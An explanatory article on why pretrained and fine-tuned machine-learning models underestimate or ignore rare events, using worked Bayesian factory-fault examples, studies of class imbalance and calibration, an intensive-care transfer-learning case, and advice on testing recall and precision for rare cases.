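# Why pretrained models neglect rare events, and how uncertainty estimates help recover them

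## Rare events, transferred knowledge and what neglect means

In most large datasets that machine-learning models learn from, a few common kinds of example account for nearly all the entries. Factory records mostly describe sound parts, and weather archives mostly cover ordinary days. A rare event is a case, class, value or transition that makes up only a small share of the data people apply a model to. Rare events often matter more than their share suggests, because missing a fault, fraud or hurricane can do far more harm than misjudging an ordinary case.

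Developers now usually build large models on transferred knowledge, which is whatever a model takes from earlier training, another model or other data before it learns its task. The source data are the data this knowledge came from, and the target data are the data for the task. Transfer greatly reduces the amount of labelling needed, but it can also carry over the source data's proportions of common and rare events, which may be wrong for the target. A model neglects a rare event when it gives the event less probability, or less effect on the output, than the available evidence warrants.

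Models neglected rare events before pretraining existed. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* reports a comparison across 26 datasets in which classification rules for the less common class had two to three times the error rate of rules for the more common one. Some of this gap comes from default labels, because most tree-building programs assign the most frequent class to any decision tree branch that covers no training examples.

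### Four kinds of rarity

A rare class is a category with few training examples. Weiss's example is a set of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. Large image collections often have a "long tail", which the thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes as a few head classes with most of the samples and many tail classes with few each. A class can also contain a rare subgroup. For example, a rare form of cancer may make up a small share of the cases labelled "cancer", and it is harder to find because it has no label of its own.

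How hard a rare class is to learn depends on its number of examples as well as its percentage of the data. One per cent of a thousand records is ten examples, too few to show much of a pattern, while one per cent of ten million is a hundred thousand. Weiss treats both situations as problems, the first because data are lacking and the second because common cases can still obscure the rare ones. He adds that rarity only has meaning relative to some distribution. People usually measure it in the training data, although they care about the underlying distribution. The two can differ by design. *LIFT+* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning for long-tailed image data, describes a setting in which some classes are rare in the training set but every class is equally frequent in the test set.

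No agreed threshold separates rare from common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classifies events as extremely rare if they make up at most 1% of the data, very rare from 1% to 5%, and moderately rare from 5% to 10%. The extremely rare group includes paper breaks in a paper mill and parts that fail at the end of a production line. The survey also uses "rare event" only for data that unfold over time, which is too narrow for work on image classification.

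An extreme value, such as the peak wind in a tropical cyclone, is rare in another way, because it lies at the far end of a continuous scale rather than in a category. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). The strongest winds cover only part of that area. A model can miss an extreme value by a little or a lot, and it may put the storm in the right place but still predict winds that are too weak.

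In a rare transition, the states before and after may both be common, and only the passage between them is unusual. Atoms in a simulated molecule can vibrate for a long time around one stable arrangement, then cross quickly to another through a short-lived transition state. A training set may therefore contain thousands of snapshots of both arrangements and almost none of the crossing. Accurate quantum-mechanical simulation is too slow to capture many crossings, so in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025) look for ways to find them with a faster learned model.

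Finally, an event may be absent from the training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) studies "gray swans", plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and Hakim and Agrawal used a weather model to search for small changes to its starting conditions that would send it towards the American East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm followed a Sandy-like track, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Such storms may have a nonzero physical probability even though none appears in the record.

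*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a language model produces an unusual output, which is a different question from how well a model predicts rare events in the world.

### How knowledge passes from one model or dataset to another

The most common way to transfer knowledge is pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model is trained first on broad source data and then on target data. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, carry the knowledge from the first stage to the second. Chalumeau and colleagues examined two weather models trained this way, FGN and an operational version of GenCast. Both were trained first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and then on HRES-fc0, the starting conditions of a high-resolution European forecasting system. Cyclones have stronger winds in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5.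 For storms in 2025, both models still produced weaker winds than those in HRES-fc0, with a distribution closer to that of ERA5.

On about 90% of the 41 storms scored for position, FGN gave more probability to the observed track than the leading physics-based ensemble did. The models' weakness was specific to intensity and seems to come from the pretraining data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that resemblance to the pretraining data does not establish that those data caused the bias, and that their comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

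In distillation, a developer trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model, usually the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than a label alone, because they show which wrong answers the teacher scored close to the right one. They also contain the teacher's errors. If the teacher assigns 1% to a fault when the probability should be 9%, a student that matches it perfectly will also assign 1%.

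A statistical prior makes the transferred knowledge explicit. The prior is the probability an outcome has before anyone counts the evidence of the present case, and it may be as simple as a fault rate copied from another factory. It may also cover every weight in a neural network. Rensmeyer and colleagues start from a pretrained model with weights θ₀ and assume that the right weights for the new task lie close by:

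θ ~ N(θ₀, σ²I)

This is a bell curve around each pretrained weight, all with the same small spread σ. Target data then shift the weights away from θ₀. The smaller σ is, the more evidence a given shift requires.

None of these routes necessarily harms performance on rare events. *EHRAdapt* (2026) adapts pretrained language models to predict the next event in a patient's health record. It represents each event by combining a semantic part, which supplies transferred knowledge of meaning, with a residual part. Removing the semantic part hurt predictions of rare events most, and the damage shrank steadily as events became more frequent. Keeping only the semantic part improved predictions for the rarest events but worsened them for events of medium and high frequency. One possible explanation is that a clinical term's meaning can substitute for missing records. *LIFT+* reports a less favorable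 pattern for CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, with large gains on head classes and smaller ones on tail classes. Whether transfer helps with a rare event therefore depends on what information the source data provide about it.

### Bayes' rule and a faulty machine part

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how much probability the evidence warrants. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

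odds of H given E = prior odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 machine parts has a fault, and a certain sensor pattern is 100 times more likely in a faulty part than in a sound one. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, so the probability that a part showing the pattern is faulty is 100/1,099, or 9.1%.

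The figure is so low because sound parts greatly outnumber faulty ones. If 1,000 of a million parts are faulty, and the pattern appears in half of the faulty parts and 0.5% of the sound ones, then 500 faulty parts and 4,995 sound ones have the pattern. Finding the pattern raises the probability of a fault about ninetyfold, but most alarms still come from sound parts.

Suppose the model takes its prior from another factory, where only 1 part in 10,000 fails. The sensor is unchanged, so the likelihood ratio is still 100. The odds of a fault become 100 to 9,999, so its probability drops to 1.0%.

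| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the pattern | Probability of a fault | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (this factory) | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% | No fault |
| 1 in 10,000 (carried over) | 1 to 9,999 | 100 to 9,999 | 1.0% | No fault |

A rule that reports only the most likely answer returns "no fault" in both rows. For it to report a fault, the pattern would have to be more than 999 times as likely with a fault as without one under the first prior, and more than 9,999 times as likely under the second. *Detecting Rare Cases*, a page in a SAS software manual, describes the same problem with the first prior's base rate. Among 100,000 card transactions with 100 frauds, quite possibly none has a probability of fraud above one half, in which case the rule would flag nothing.

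The formula also shows that evidence cannot raise the probability of an event absent from the data if the model takes the observed frequency as its prior. The prior odds are then zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. A positive prior has to come from knowledge outside that data, such as physics or a related dataset.

### Low, too low, or discarded

A low probability can be correct. In the factory where 1 part in 1,000 fails, about ten of every eleven parts that show the pattern are sound, so a model that reports a 9.1% chance of failure for those parts is not neglecting failures. The 1.0% figure would also be correct in the factory it came from.

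An estimate of 1.0% is too low when the model is used in the wrong factory, but whether the model neglects the fault depends on the available evidence. On the first day, before anyone has inspected a local part, the borrowed rate may be the best estimate available. Over 20,000 local parts, the borrowed rate predicts about two faults, and the true rate about twenty. If inspectors have found twenty and the model's estimate is still 1.0%, it neglects the fault.

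In the other form of neglect, the model estimates the probability correctly but the final output leaves it out. Suppose the model correctly reports a 9.1% probability of a fault, but the factory's software passes on only the most likely answer. The sensor pattern then has no effect on what the operator sees. Whether this matters depends on what each error costs. Lecture slides from LMU Munich give the general rule: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even if it is a less probable class. If a missed fault costs twenty times as much as an unnecessary inspection, inspection has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 9.1%, the part should therefore go to inspection, and "no fault" is the wrong output. If the two errors cost the same and the software must give one answer, "no fault" is the right output and does not count as neglect.

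The two failures can occur together, and fixing one may not be enough. With the borrowed prior, the part passes even under the cost-based rule, because 1.0% is below 4.8%. It also passes with the correct prior if the rule is to choose the most likely answer. It goes to inspection only when the probability is correct and the rule is suitable.

### Uncertainty and calibration

An operator can't tell from the figure 9.1% how firmly to believe it, because it might rest on a million inspected parts or on three faults that someone happened to record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the case itself, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Their example is a coin toss, where even the best possible model can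 give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be as unsure of this as of a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

In the factory, sound and faulty parts can produce the same sensor pattern, and the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the fault rate itself is epistemic, and it tends to be larger for rare events because there are few examples from which to estimate the rate. The division between the two depends on what is measured. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an X-ray might distinguish parts that produce the same sensor pattern.

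Researchers do not agree on exact definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, each of which predicts a different answer with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is measured by disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. Disagreement is the more practical measure for finding rare events because it can be computed from an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. However, low disagreement does not prove that the models have learned the case well.

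Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 parts a 9.1% chance of being faulty, about 91 of them turn out faulty. A model can rank every faulty part above every sound one and still be poorly calibrated, for example if its probabilities are ten times too small. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.031, or about three percentage points, between its pretrained model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. That is a good result for estimating how common a condition is across a population, but for an event with a true probability of 1%, an average gap of that size could hide a large relative error.

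A calibrated model can be useless for finding faults. A model that assigns 0.1% to every part in the first factory is perfectly calibrated but does not use the sensor reading. Calibration also depends on the base rate, as Stucchio shows in a blog post, so it changes when a model is moved to a factory with a different fault rate. The model with the borrowed prior was calibrated where 1 part in 10,000 fails. In the new factory, 9.1% of the parts to which it assigns 1.0% are faulty.

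## How transferred knowledge outweighs rare cases

A model trained only on the new factory's records has no transferred fault rate to overcome, but it can still learn about faults slowly and badly. Ordinary training causes some of the neglect that looks like an effect of transfer, so it helps to start with a model that has no transferred knowledge.

### How average loss weights rare examples

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the model gave the correct class 90%, its loss on that example is 0.11. If it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training reduces the average over all examples, which can be regrouped by class:

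average loss = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_cL_c

Here π_k is the share of examples in class k, and L_k is the average loss within that class. When 1 part in 1,000 is faulty, faulty parts have a weight of 0.001, so lowering their average loss by 1 improves the overall average only as much as lowering the average loss on sound parts by about 0.001.

Developers usually estimate this average from a small random batch of examples at each step. The chance that a batch of n examples contains no case of an event with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a sample makes a possible event look impossible. If 1 in 1,000 parts is faulty, 77% of batches of 256 contain no faults, and in those steps the model adjusts to sound parts alone. The remaining batches make up for this on average,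 because a single fault in a batch of 256 has almost four times the weight that faults have in the full average.

Larger batches remove the gaps but not the small weight. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem that has one weight w_k per class and a best value of zero for each. Gradient descent moves every weight against the slope of the average loss, multiplied by a step size α. After t steps, the remaining error is:

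w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)ᵗ w_k(0)

With a step size of 1, the weight for sound parts loses 99.9% of its error in one step. The weight for faults still has 37% of its error after 1,000 steps and takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1%. A much larger step size would make the weight for faults converge faster but make the weight for sound parts unstable.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. The rare classes together made up half the data, but gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, even though it used the whole dataset at every step. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, made progress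 on both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent, which supports the explanation that it struggled with these classes because they were rare.

*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for a minimal language model that learns only how often each word occurs. The gradient for each word's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, is the predicted frequency minus the true one. For rare words both numbers are usually tiny, so the updates are tiny too, even when the gradient is exact. Sign descent avoids this problem by using only the sign of each logit's gradient, so every logit moves the same distance. Why Adam also does well in this setting is still an open theoretical question.

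Both papers are about the speed of training, and imbalance does not always slow it down. Kunstner and colleagues built imbalanced datasets on which gradient descent fitted every class quickly because the examples shared almost no features. Large language models are usually trained with Adam or its variants, so imbalance should slow their training less than it would under plain gradient descent.

### The curse of rarity

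Rare events can also make the gradient noisy. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe training in which only a small share p of the examples carries useful information. Let Y be the gradient of one weight on a random example, and let μ be its average. Suppose the normal examples contribute zero on average, so that μ comes entirely from the rare ones. One could then set the contribution of every normal example to zero without changing the average of the estimate. If squared gradients are also as large on rare examples as on all examples, the variances for a single draw compare as follows:

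Var(rare only) = p E[Y²] − μ² ≤ p (E[Y²] − μ²) = p Var(all)

When a rare event makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, keeping the normal examples makes the variance at least 1,000 times as large, so a developer would need batches at least 1,000 times as large to bring the noise back down. Liu and Feng write this factor as 10ʳ, where the rarity r is −log₁₀ p and p is the event's probability. They say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which means it grows as 1/p.

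The gradient remains correct on average despite the extra variance. The factor of 1,000 assumes that squared gradients are about equally large and that sound parts contribute almost nothing to the average gradient. These two conditions rarely hold together in ordinary classification. Liu and Feng expect the first to hold at the start of training, when the weights are random, but the model has not yet learned the sound parts, so they still contribute a lot to the average gradient. Later their average contribution approaches zero, but their individual gradients usually shrink as well and add less noise. The assumptions fit better in the paper's own example of safety testing, where a model learns to make surrounding cars behave dangerously and learns almost nothing from ordinary driving. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, though the size of the factor depends on both.

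In autonomous vehicle perception, the ratio of common to rare examples often exceeds a million to one. Liu and Feng cite a survey in which existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

### Why rarity alone does not bias probabilities

Slow or noisy training can still end in the right place. Suppose that among parts with identical sensor readings, a share p is faulty, and the model gives each a fault probability of q. The average cross-entropy is:

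L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p, whether p is 50% or 0.001%. A sufficiently flexible model trained to the lowest possible loss on unlimited data would therefore give every rare event its true probability.

Misestimating the probability of a rare event raises the average loss very little, though. If the true probability is 0.1% and the model predicts 0.01%, the average loss is only 0.0014 above its minimum. The same tenfold error on a 50% event adds 0.83, almost 600 times as much. A model can thus have a nearly perfect average loss and still get the probability of a rare fault wrong by a factor of ten.

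*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on equal numbers of events and non-events improves models, as it ought to if imbalance itself biases them. The study used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, where events made up 1.85% to 35% of cases. It balanced the training data by removing common cases, duplicating rare ones or generating synthetic rare ones with SMOTE. None of these methods made the models systematically better at ranking patients with the event above patients without it. Calibration got worse, and the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Earlier work had often not checked for this problem, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it examined.

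These results do not cover extreme scarcity. Based on the reported dataset sizes and event rates, even the clinical dataset with the fewest events had about 180, and the largest had about 68,000. By comparison, the rare classes in the MNIST experiment had five images each.

King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events on average, sometimes by a meaningful amount even in samples of several thousand. This standard model converts a weighted sum of inputs, called the logit, into a probability. Part of the error comes from computing the probability from a single best estimate of the weights. Suppose the best estimate of a fault's logit is −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10%, but −5.9 (0.27%) and −7.9 (0.04%) are equally plausible. The average of those two probabilities is about 0.16%,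 so ignoring uncertainty about the logit makes the fault look rarer than it should.

The number of events matters more here than their percentage. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the variance of a logistic regression model's estimates shrinks with the number of events rather than the number of records. The number of events needed also depends on the number of weights, and *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events per variable. This rule comes from logistic regression and does not carry over directly to neural networks, which often have far more weights than examples.

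### Squared error and extreme values

Models that predict a quantity, such as rainfall, often use squared error as their loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 100 mm of rain and otherwise no rain. If the model predicts m millimetres, its expected loss is:

0.01 × (100 − m)² + 0.99 × m²

The expected loss is lowest at m = 1, the mean, where it is 99. It is 100 for predicting no rain and 9,900 for predicting the storm. The best forecast under this loss is therefore an amount of rain that never falls. The model would forecast 100 mm only if it were certain of the storm. A model that gives probabilities for several rainfall bands could instead put 1% on the band that contains 100 mm, so its forecast would still show the chance of a storm.

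More data of the same kind would not change the 1 mm forecast, because 1 mm is already the correct mean. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) reports the same effect in astronomy. Its neural network had almost no average error, but it predicted the largest values too low and the smallest too high. The inputs did not contain everything that determined the true values, so the predictions stayed closer to the mean. Such a model's predictions can be right on average for cases grouped by predicted value and still be too low for the cases with the highest true values. A rainfall model can therefore underestimate the days that turn out wettest even if it uses its inputs well.

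Noisy inputs flatten extremes further. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives the effect for a straight-line fit, whose slope shrinks by a factor λ:

λ = 1 / (1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²)

Here σ_x is the spread of the measurement errors, and σ_range is the spread of the true input values. If the errors have half the spread of the true values, λ is 0.8, and a case that should lie 10 units above the mean is predicted to lie only 8 units above it on average. The follow-up paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), notes that errors in the target values do not cause this bias, so cleaning the labels would not remove it. The smaller slope is still the best straight-line predictor under squared error if new inputs are equally noisy, but it is too small when the model is applied to cleaner measurements.

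### What transfer adds

Minimizing cross-entropy is guaranteed to give true probabilities only for the data used in training. The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 was correct for the old factory, so fine-tuning has to undo an accurate estimate from the first stage of training.

Fine-tuning can take a long time to correct a pretrained model's estimate of how often a rare event occurs. Suppose the model starts with a fault rate of 0.01%, the true rate is 0.1%, and fine-tuning adjusts only the logit that sets the overall rate, using exact gradients and a step size of 1. Each step moves the logit by the difference between the current rate and the true rate, which is less than 0.001. Raising the estimate to 0.05%, half the true rate, takes about 2,200 steps. Fine-tuning runs are often short and use small step sizes, so the old rate can persist even though the target data contradict it. A later section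 describes experiments in which image models inherited such preferences and student models acquired them from their teachers.

Transferred features can also make rare cases indistinguishable from common ones. Many developers freeze the pretrained part of a network, which turns an input into features, and train only a small "head" that turns the features into an answer. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard forms of transfer. If two inputs have identical features, any head gives them identical outputs. Suppose a feature extractor trained on photographs of animals produces the same features for 1,000 parts, ten of which have a hairline crack. The head's best estimate is then a 1% chance of a crack for every part. More labels would make that estimate more precise, and weighting cracks more heavily in training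 would raise it for the sound parts too. Only different features or a further measurement can separate the cracked parts.

Freezing does help with rare events, because it leaves fewer weights to estimate from the few events available. If the frozen features represent the crack, 20 examples may be enough to train a small head but far too few to retrain the whole network.

### Two events in twenty cases

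A prior can also be stronger than the target evidence, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose records from a source factory suggest a fault rate of 0.1%, and an analyst treats this knowledge as worth 1,000 observations. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express a prior for a rate. Beta(a, b) works as if the analyst had already seen a events and b non-events, so the prior here is Beta(1, 999). In the target factory, inspectors then find two faults in 20 parts. Updating the prior only requires adding the counts:

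estimated rate = (1 + 2) / (1,000 + 20) = 0.29%

The rate in the sample is 10%. The estimate is a weighted average of 10% and 0.1%, and the sample gets only 20/1,020 of the weight, or about 2%. If the target rate really is 10%, the prior takes a long time to give way:

| Target parts inspected | Faults found at a 10% rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.29% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.05% |
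| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

Whether 0.29% is too low depends on how relevant the source is. If both factories use the same machines and materials, and the 20 parts are a random sample, the analyst in effect has 1,020 comparable observations, and 0.29% is the better estimate. It is also the better estimate if inspectors picked the 20 parts because they looked suspicious, since the sample then overstates the rate.

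If the target factory has switched to a new alloy, the source records may be a poor guide to its parts. The 10% estimate is then more sensible, although 20 parts are too few to make it precise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which is wide but still excludes 0.29%.

The data suggest that something has changed, because under the source prior the chance of finding two or more faults in 20 parts is only about 1 in 2,700. Suppose the analyst had allowed a 1% chance that the new factory was different and, if it was, had treated every fault rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Two faults in 20 parts would then raise the chance that the factory was different from 1% to 57%, and the combined estimate of the fault rate would be about 7.9%. The original prior gives such a low estimate of the fault rate because it assigns almost no probability to a difference between the factories.

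In *Being Bayesian in the 2020s*, Bon, Bretherton and colleagues (2023) use "naive updating" to mean counting all source evidence at full weight. They warn that this can worsen predictions when source and target differ, an effect called negative transfer. The usual remedy, covered in a later section, is to discount the source prior.

The same prior can keep the estimated rate of a rare event from falling to zero. If the true fault rate is 0.1%, 98% of samples of 20 parts contain no faults, so an analyst who relied only on the target sample would usually conclude that faults never happen. With the source prior, the estimate after 20 fault-free parts is 1/1,020, or 0.098%, which is almost exactly the true rate.

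### Penalties toward pretrained weights

In a neural network, the bell curve around the pretrained weights from the previous section can take the place of the factory prior. To apply it in training, the developer adds a penalty to the total loss on the target data:

total target loss + Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² / (2σ²)

Here θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning, θ₀ᵢ is its pretrained value, and σ is the spread of the bell curve. Near the best values, the loss often behaves roughly like a quadratic curve. A single weight then moves this fraction of the way from its pretrained value to the value that would fit the target data best:

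m / (m + m₀)

Here m is the number of target examples that affect the weight, and h is the curvature of the loss for one such example. The penalty has the same effect on the weight as m₀ = 1/(σ²h) of these examples, so m₀ has the same role as the 1,000 observations in the factory prior.

Suppose the penalty on each weight counts as much as 100 examples. A weight that matters for 10,000 sound parts moves 99% of the way to its new best value, while one that matters only for ten cracked parts moves 9% of the way. The same penalty therefore holds back the rare case far more. Real networks share most weights among many classes, so the contrast is usually less clear-cut.

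A short fine-tuning run has a similar effect even without a penalty. Suppose the toy problem with one weight per class is trained for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1. The weight for a class that makes up 0.1% of the data would still be about 90% of its initial distance from its best value, while the weight for a class that makes up half the data would have almost reached its best value.

Unlike the factory prior, which always pulled the estimate towards 0.1%, a weight penalty pulls the model towards its pretrained behaviour. This protects any existing ability to recognise cracks from the effect of training on thousands of sound parts in the target data, but it also preserves any tendency to confuse cracks with scratches.

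### Rare conditions in intensive care

Transferred knowledge can be the main reason a model works on rare cases at all. The health-record model in the previous section did worst on rare events without its pretrained knowledge of clinical terms. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this in more detail in *Bridging data gaps of rare conditions in ICU* with KnowRare, a system that predicts outcomes for intensive-care patients with rare diagnoses.

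Zhu and colleagues used two American datasets. MIMIC-III covers 46,520 patients from one hospital, and eICU covers 139,367 patients from 208 hospitals. They counted a condition as rare if fewer than 1 in 2,000 patients had it. They then selected the ten least common conditions with at least ten patients and at least one positive outcome for each prediction task. In MIMIC-III, the models predicted death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 30 days. In eICU, they predicted death in intensive care, the remaining length of stay, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had.

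KnowRare first trains a network to predict the next step in the records of patients with all kinds of conditions. It also builds a graph of similarities between conditions, based on how often they occur together, how similar their patients' measurements are and which drugs they share. For each rare condition, it picks the most similar conditions as sources. It then fine-tunes the network on patients with the rare condition and patients with the source conditions together. Meanwhile, a second network learns to distinguish the two groups, and KnowRare adjusts the first network's features to make that difficult.

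The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises towards 1 as a model finds more of the true events with fewer false alarms. The table compares KnowRare with an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) trained on either the rare conditions alone or all conditions.

| Prediction | LSTM, rare conditions only | LSTM, all conditions | KnowRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | 0.339 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
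| Readmission within 30 days | 0.370 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.427 | 0.569 | 0.709 |
| Remaining length of stay | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Acute conditions | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.244 |

For the two MIMIC-III tasks, most of the improvement came from adding patients with other conditions, and KnowRare's more elaborate method added little. Adding all patients barely changed how well the LSTM predicted length of stay and identified acute conditions. It made the other two standard networks worse at identifying acute conditions, and made one of them, a transformer, worse at predicting length of stay too.

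Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of source conditions from 1% to 100% of those available. Performance generally peaked at 10 to 20%, then fell sharply on the three eICU tasks before levelling off. Length of stay was an exception, with its best result at 1%. They suggest that length of stay depends heavily on bed availability and discharge policies, which differ between hospitals and have little to do with a patient's illness. They did not test this explanation separately.

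Choosing the right sources had a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues removed the step that selects similar conditions, the score for death in intensive care fell from 0.709 to 0.573, and that for length of stay fell from 0.206 to 0.065. Removing pretraining instead lowered the scores to 0.628 and 0.134. In eICU, about 90% of the selected conditions came from a different category of the standard diagnostic coding system than the rare condition. For aplastic anaemia, a blood disorder, KnowRare mostly selected injuries and poisonings, which is plausible because toxic exposure can cause aplastic anaemia.

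KnowRare had the highest score on all five tasks, but its lead over the best competing method was clear only for death in intensive care. For death within 90 days, it scored 0.744 against 0.737, but its results varied by about 0.05 between runs. For length of stay, it scored 0.509 on a second measure of how well it ranked patients, where 0.5 is chance. The study shows that data from patients with common conditions can help a model predict outcomes for patients with rare ones. Those outcomes need not be rare, however, and the study does not test whether transfer gives a 1-in-1,000 outcome the right probability.

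### When transfer helps and when it harms

A pretrained model can carry over both what a rare event looks like and how often it happened in the source data. In the factory example, only the fault rate was wrong, and replacing the whole model would also discard what it had learned about the sensor pattern.

Transfer is most likely to help when the target data contain very few events and the source contains cases that share their important features, even if those cases have different labels, as with the sources for aplastic anaemia. Transfer is most likely to harm when the source has a different event rate or does not distinguish the rare case from a common one, and the target data or fine-tuning are too limited to correct this.

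Before choosing a source, developers can use transferability metrics to estimate how well a pretrained model or dataset will suit a new task. Wang and colleagues review these metrics and find no agreement on which is most reliable. Most metrics also give one score for the whole task, which can hide harm to a rare class. Suppose a new source lowers the loss on sound parts by 0.01 and raises the loss on faulty parts by 5. If 1 part in 1,000 is faulty, the average loss still falls by about 0.005, so a developer who compared only the averages would choose the new source even though it is much worse at recognising faults.

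## How to test a model for neglect of rare events

Overall accuracy can hide a model's neglect of rare events. If 1 in 1,000 machine parts is faulty, a program that always answers "no fault" is 99.9% accurate but never finds a fault. A useful test therefore examines rare events separately. The tester chooses the events before looking at any results, measures how many the model finds and how many of its alarms are right, and checks its probabilities for the cases most at risk. The tester also compares the model with one trained without transfer, because the other steps don't show what transfer contributed.

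### Choosing the events first

A tester who searches the results for the worst classes can find neglect where there is none. Suppose a model has 40 rare classes with 20 test examples each, and in the long run it recognises 75% of the examples in every class. The chance that at least one class will score 55% or lower in the test is still 81%. If the tester reports only that class, the model will seem to neglect it, even though it would score 75% on average with new examples.

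The definition of a rare event has to be precise enough that two people would pick the same cases. "Cracks longer than 2 mm" meets this standard, but "serious faults" does not. For temperature or wind, a tester can take a threshold from historical data, such as the highest value recorded at a place before the test period.

### Recall, precision and sample size

Recall is the share of actual events that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In the factory where 1 part in 1,000 fails, half of the faulty parts show the sensor pattern. An alarm that goes off whenever the pattern appears therefore has a recall of 50%, and its precision is 9.1%.

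Precision depends on the fault rate as well as on the sensor. If 1 part in 10,000 is faulty, the same alarm still has 50% recall but only 1.0% precision. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound parts, its precision would be 99%. Testers often add rare cases to a test set to reduce labelling, and they then have to correct the precision for the real fault rate.

Recall and precision also depend on the probability threshold for setting off an alarm. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Zhu and colleagues used for intensive-care patients, combines all thresholds. It is useful for comparing models, but an operator works with one threshold and needs to know the recall and precision at that threshold.

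These measures are uncertain when events are rare. Suppose a test contains 20 faults and the model finds 12. Its recall is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the model may miss most faults or fewer than a quarter of them. Collecting 20 faults takes about 20,000 parts. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the number of faults grows. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions.

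| Faults in the test | Faults found | 95% interval for recall | Parts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 100,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 400,000 |

These intervals assume that the faults are independent. If one worn tool caused all 20, the test says little about faults with other causes.

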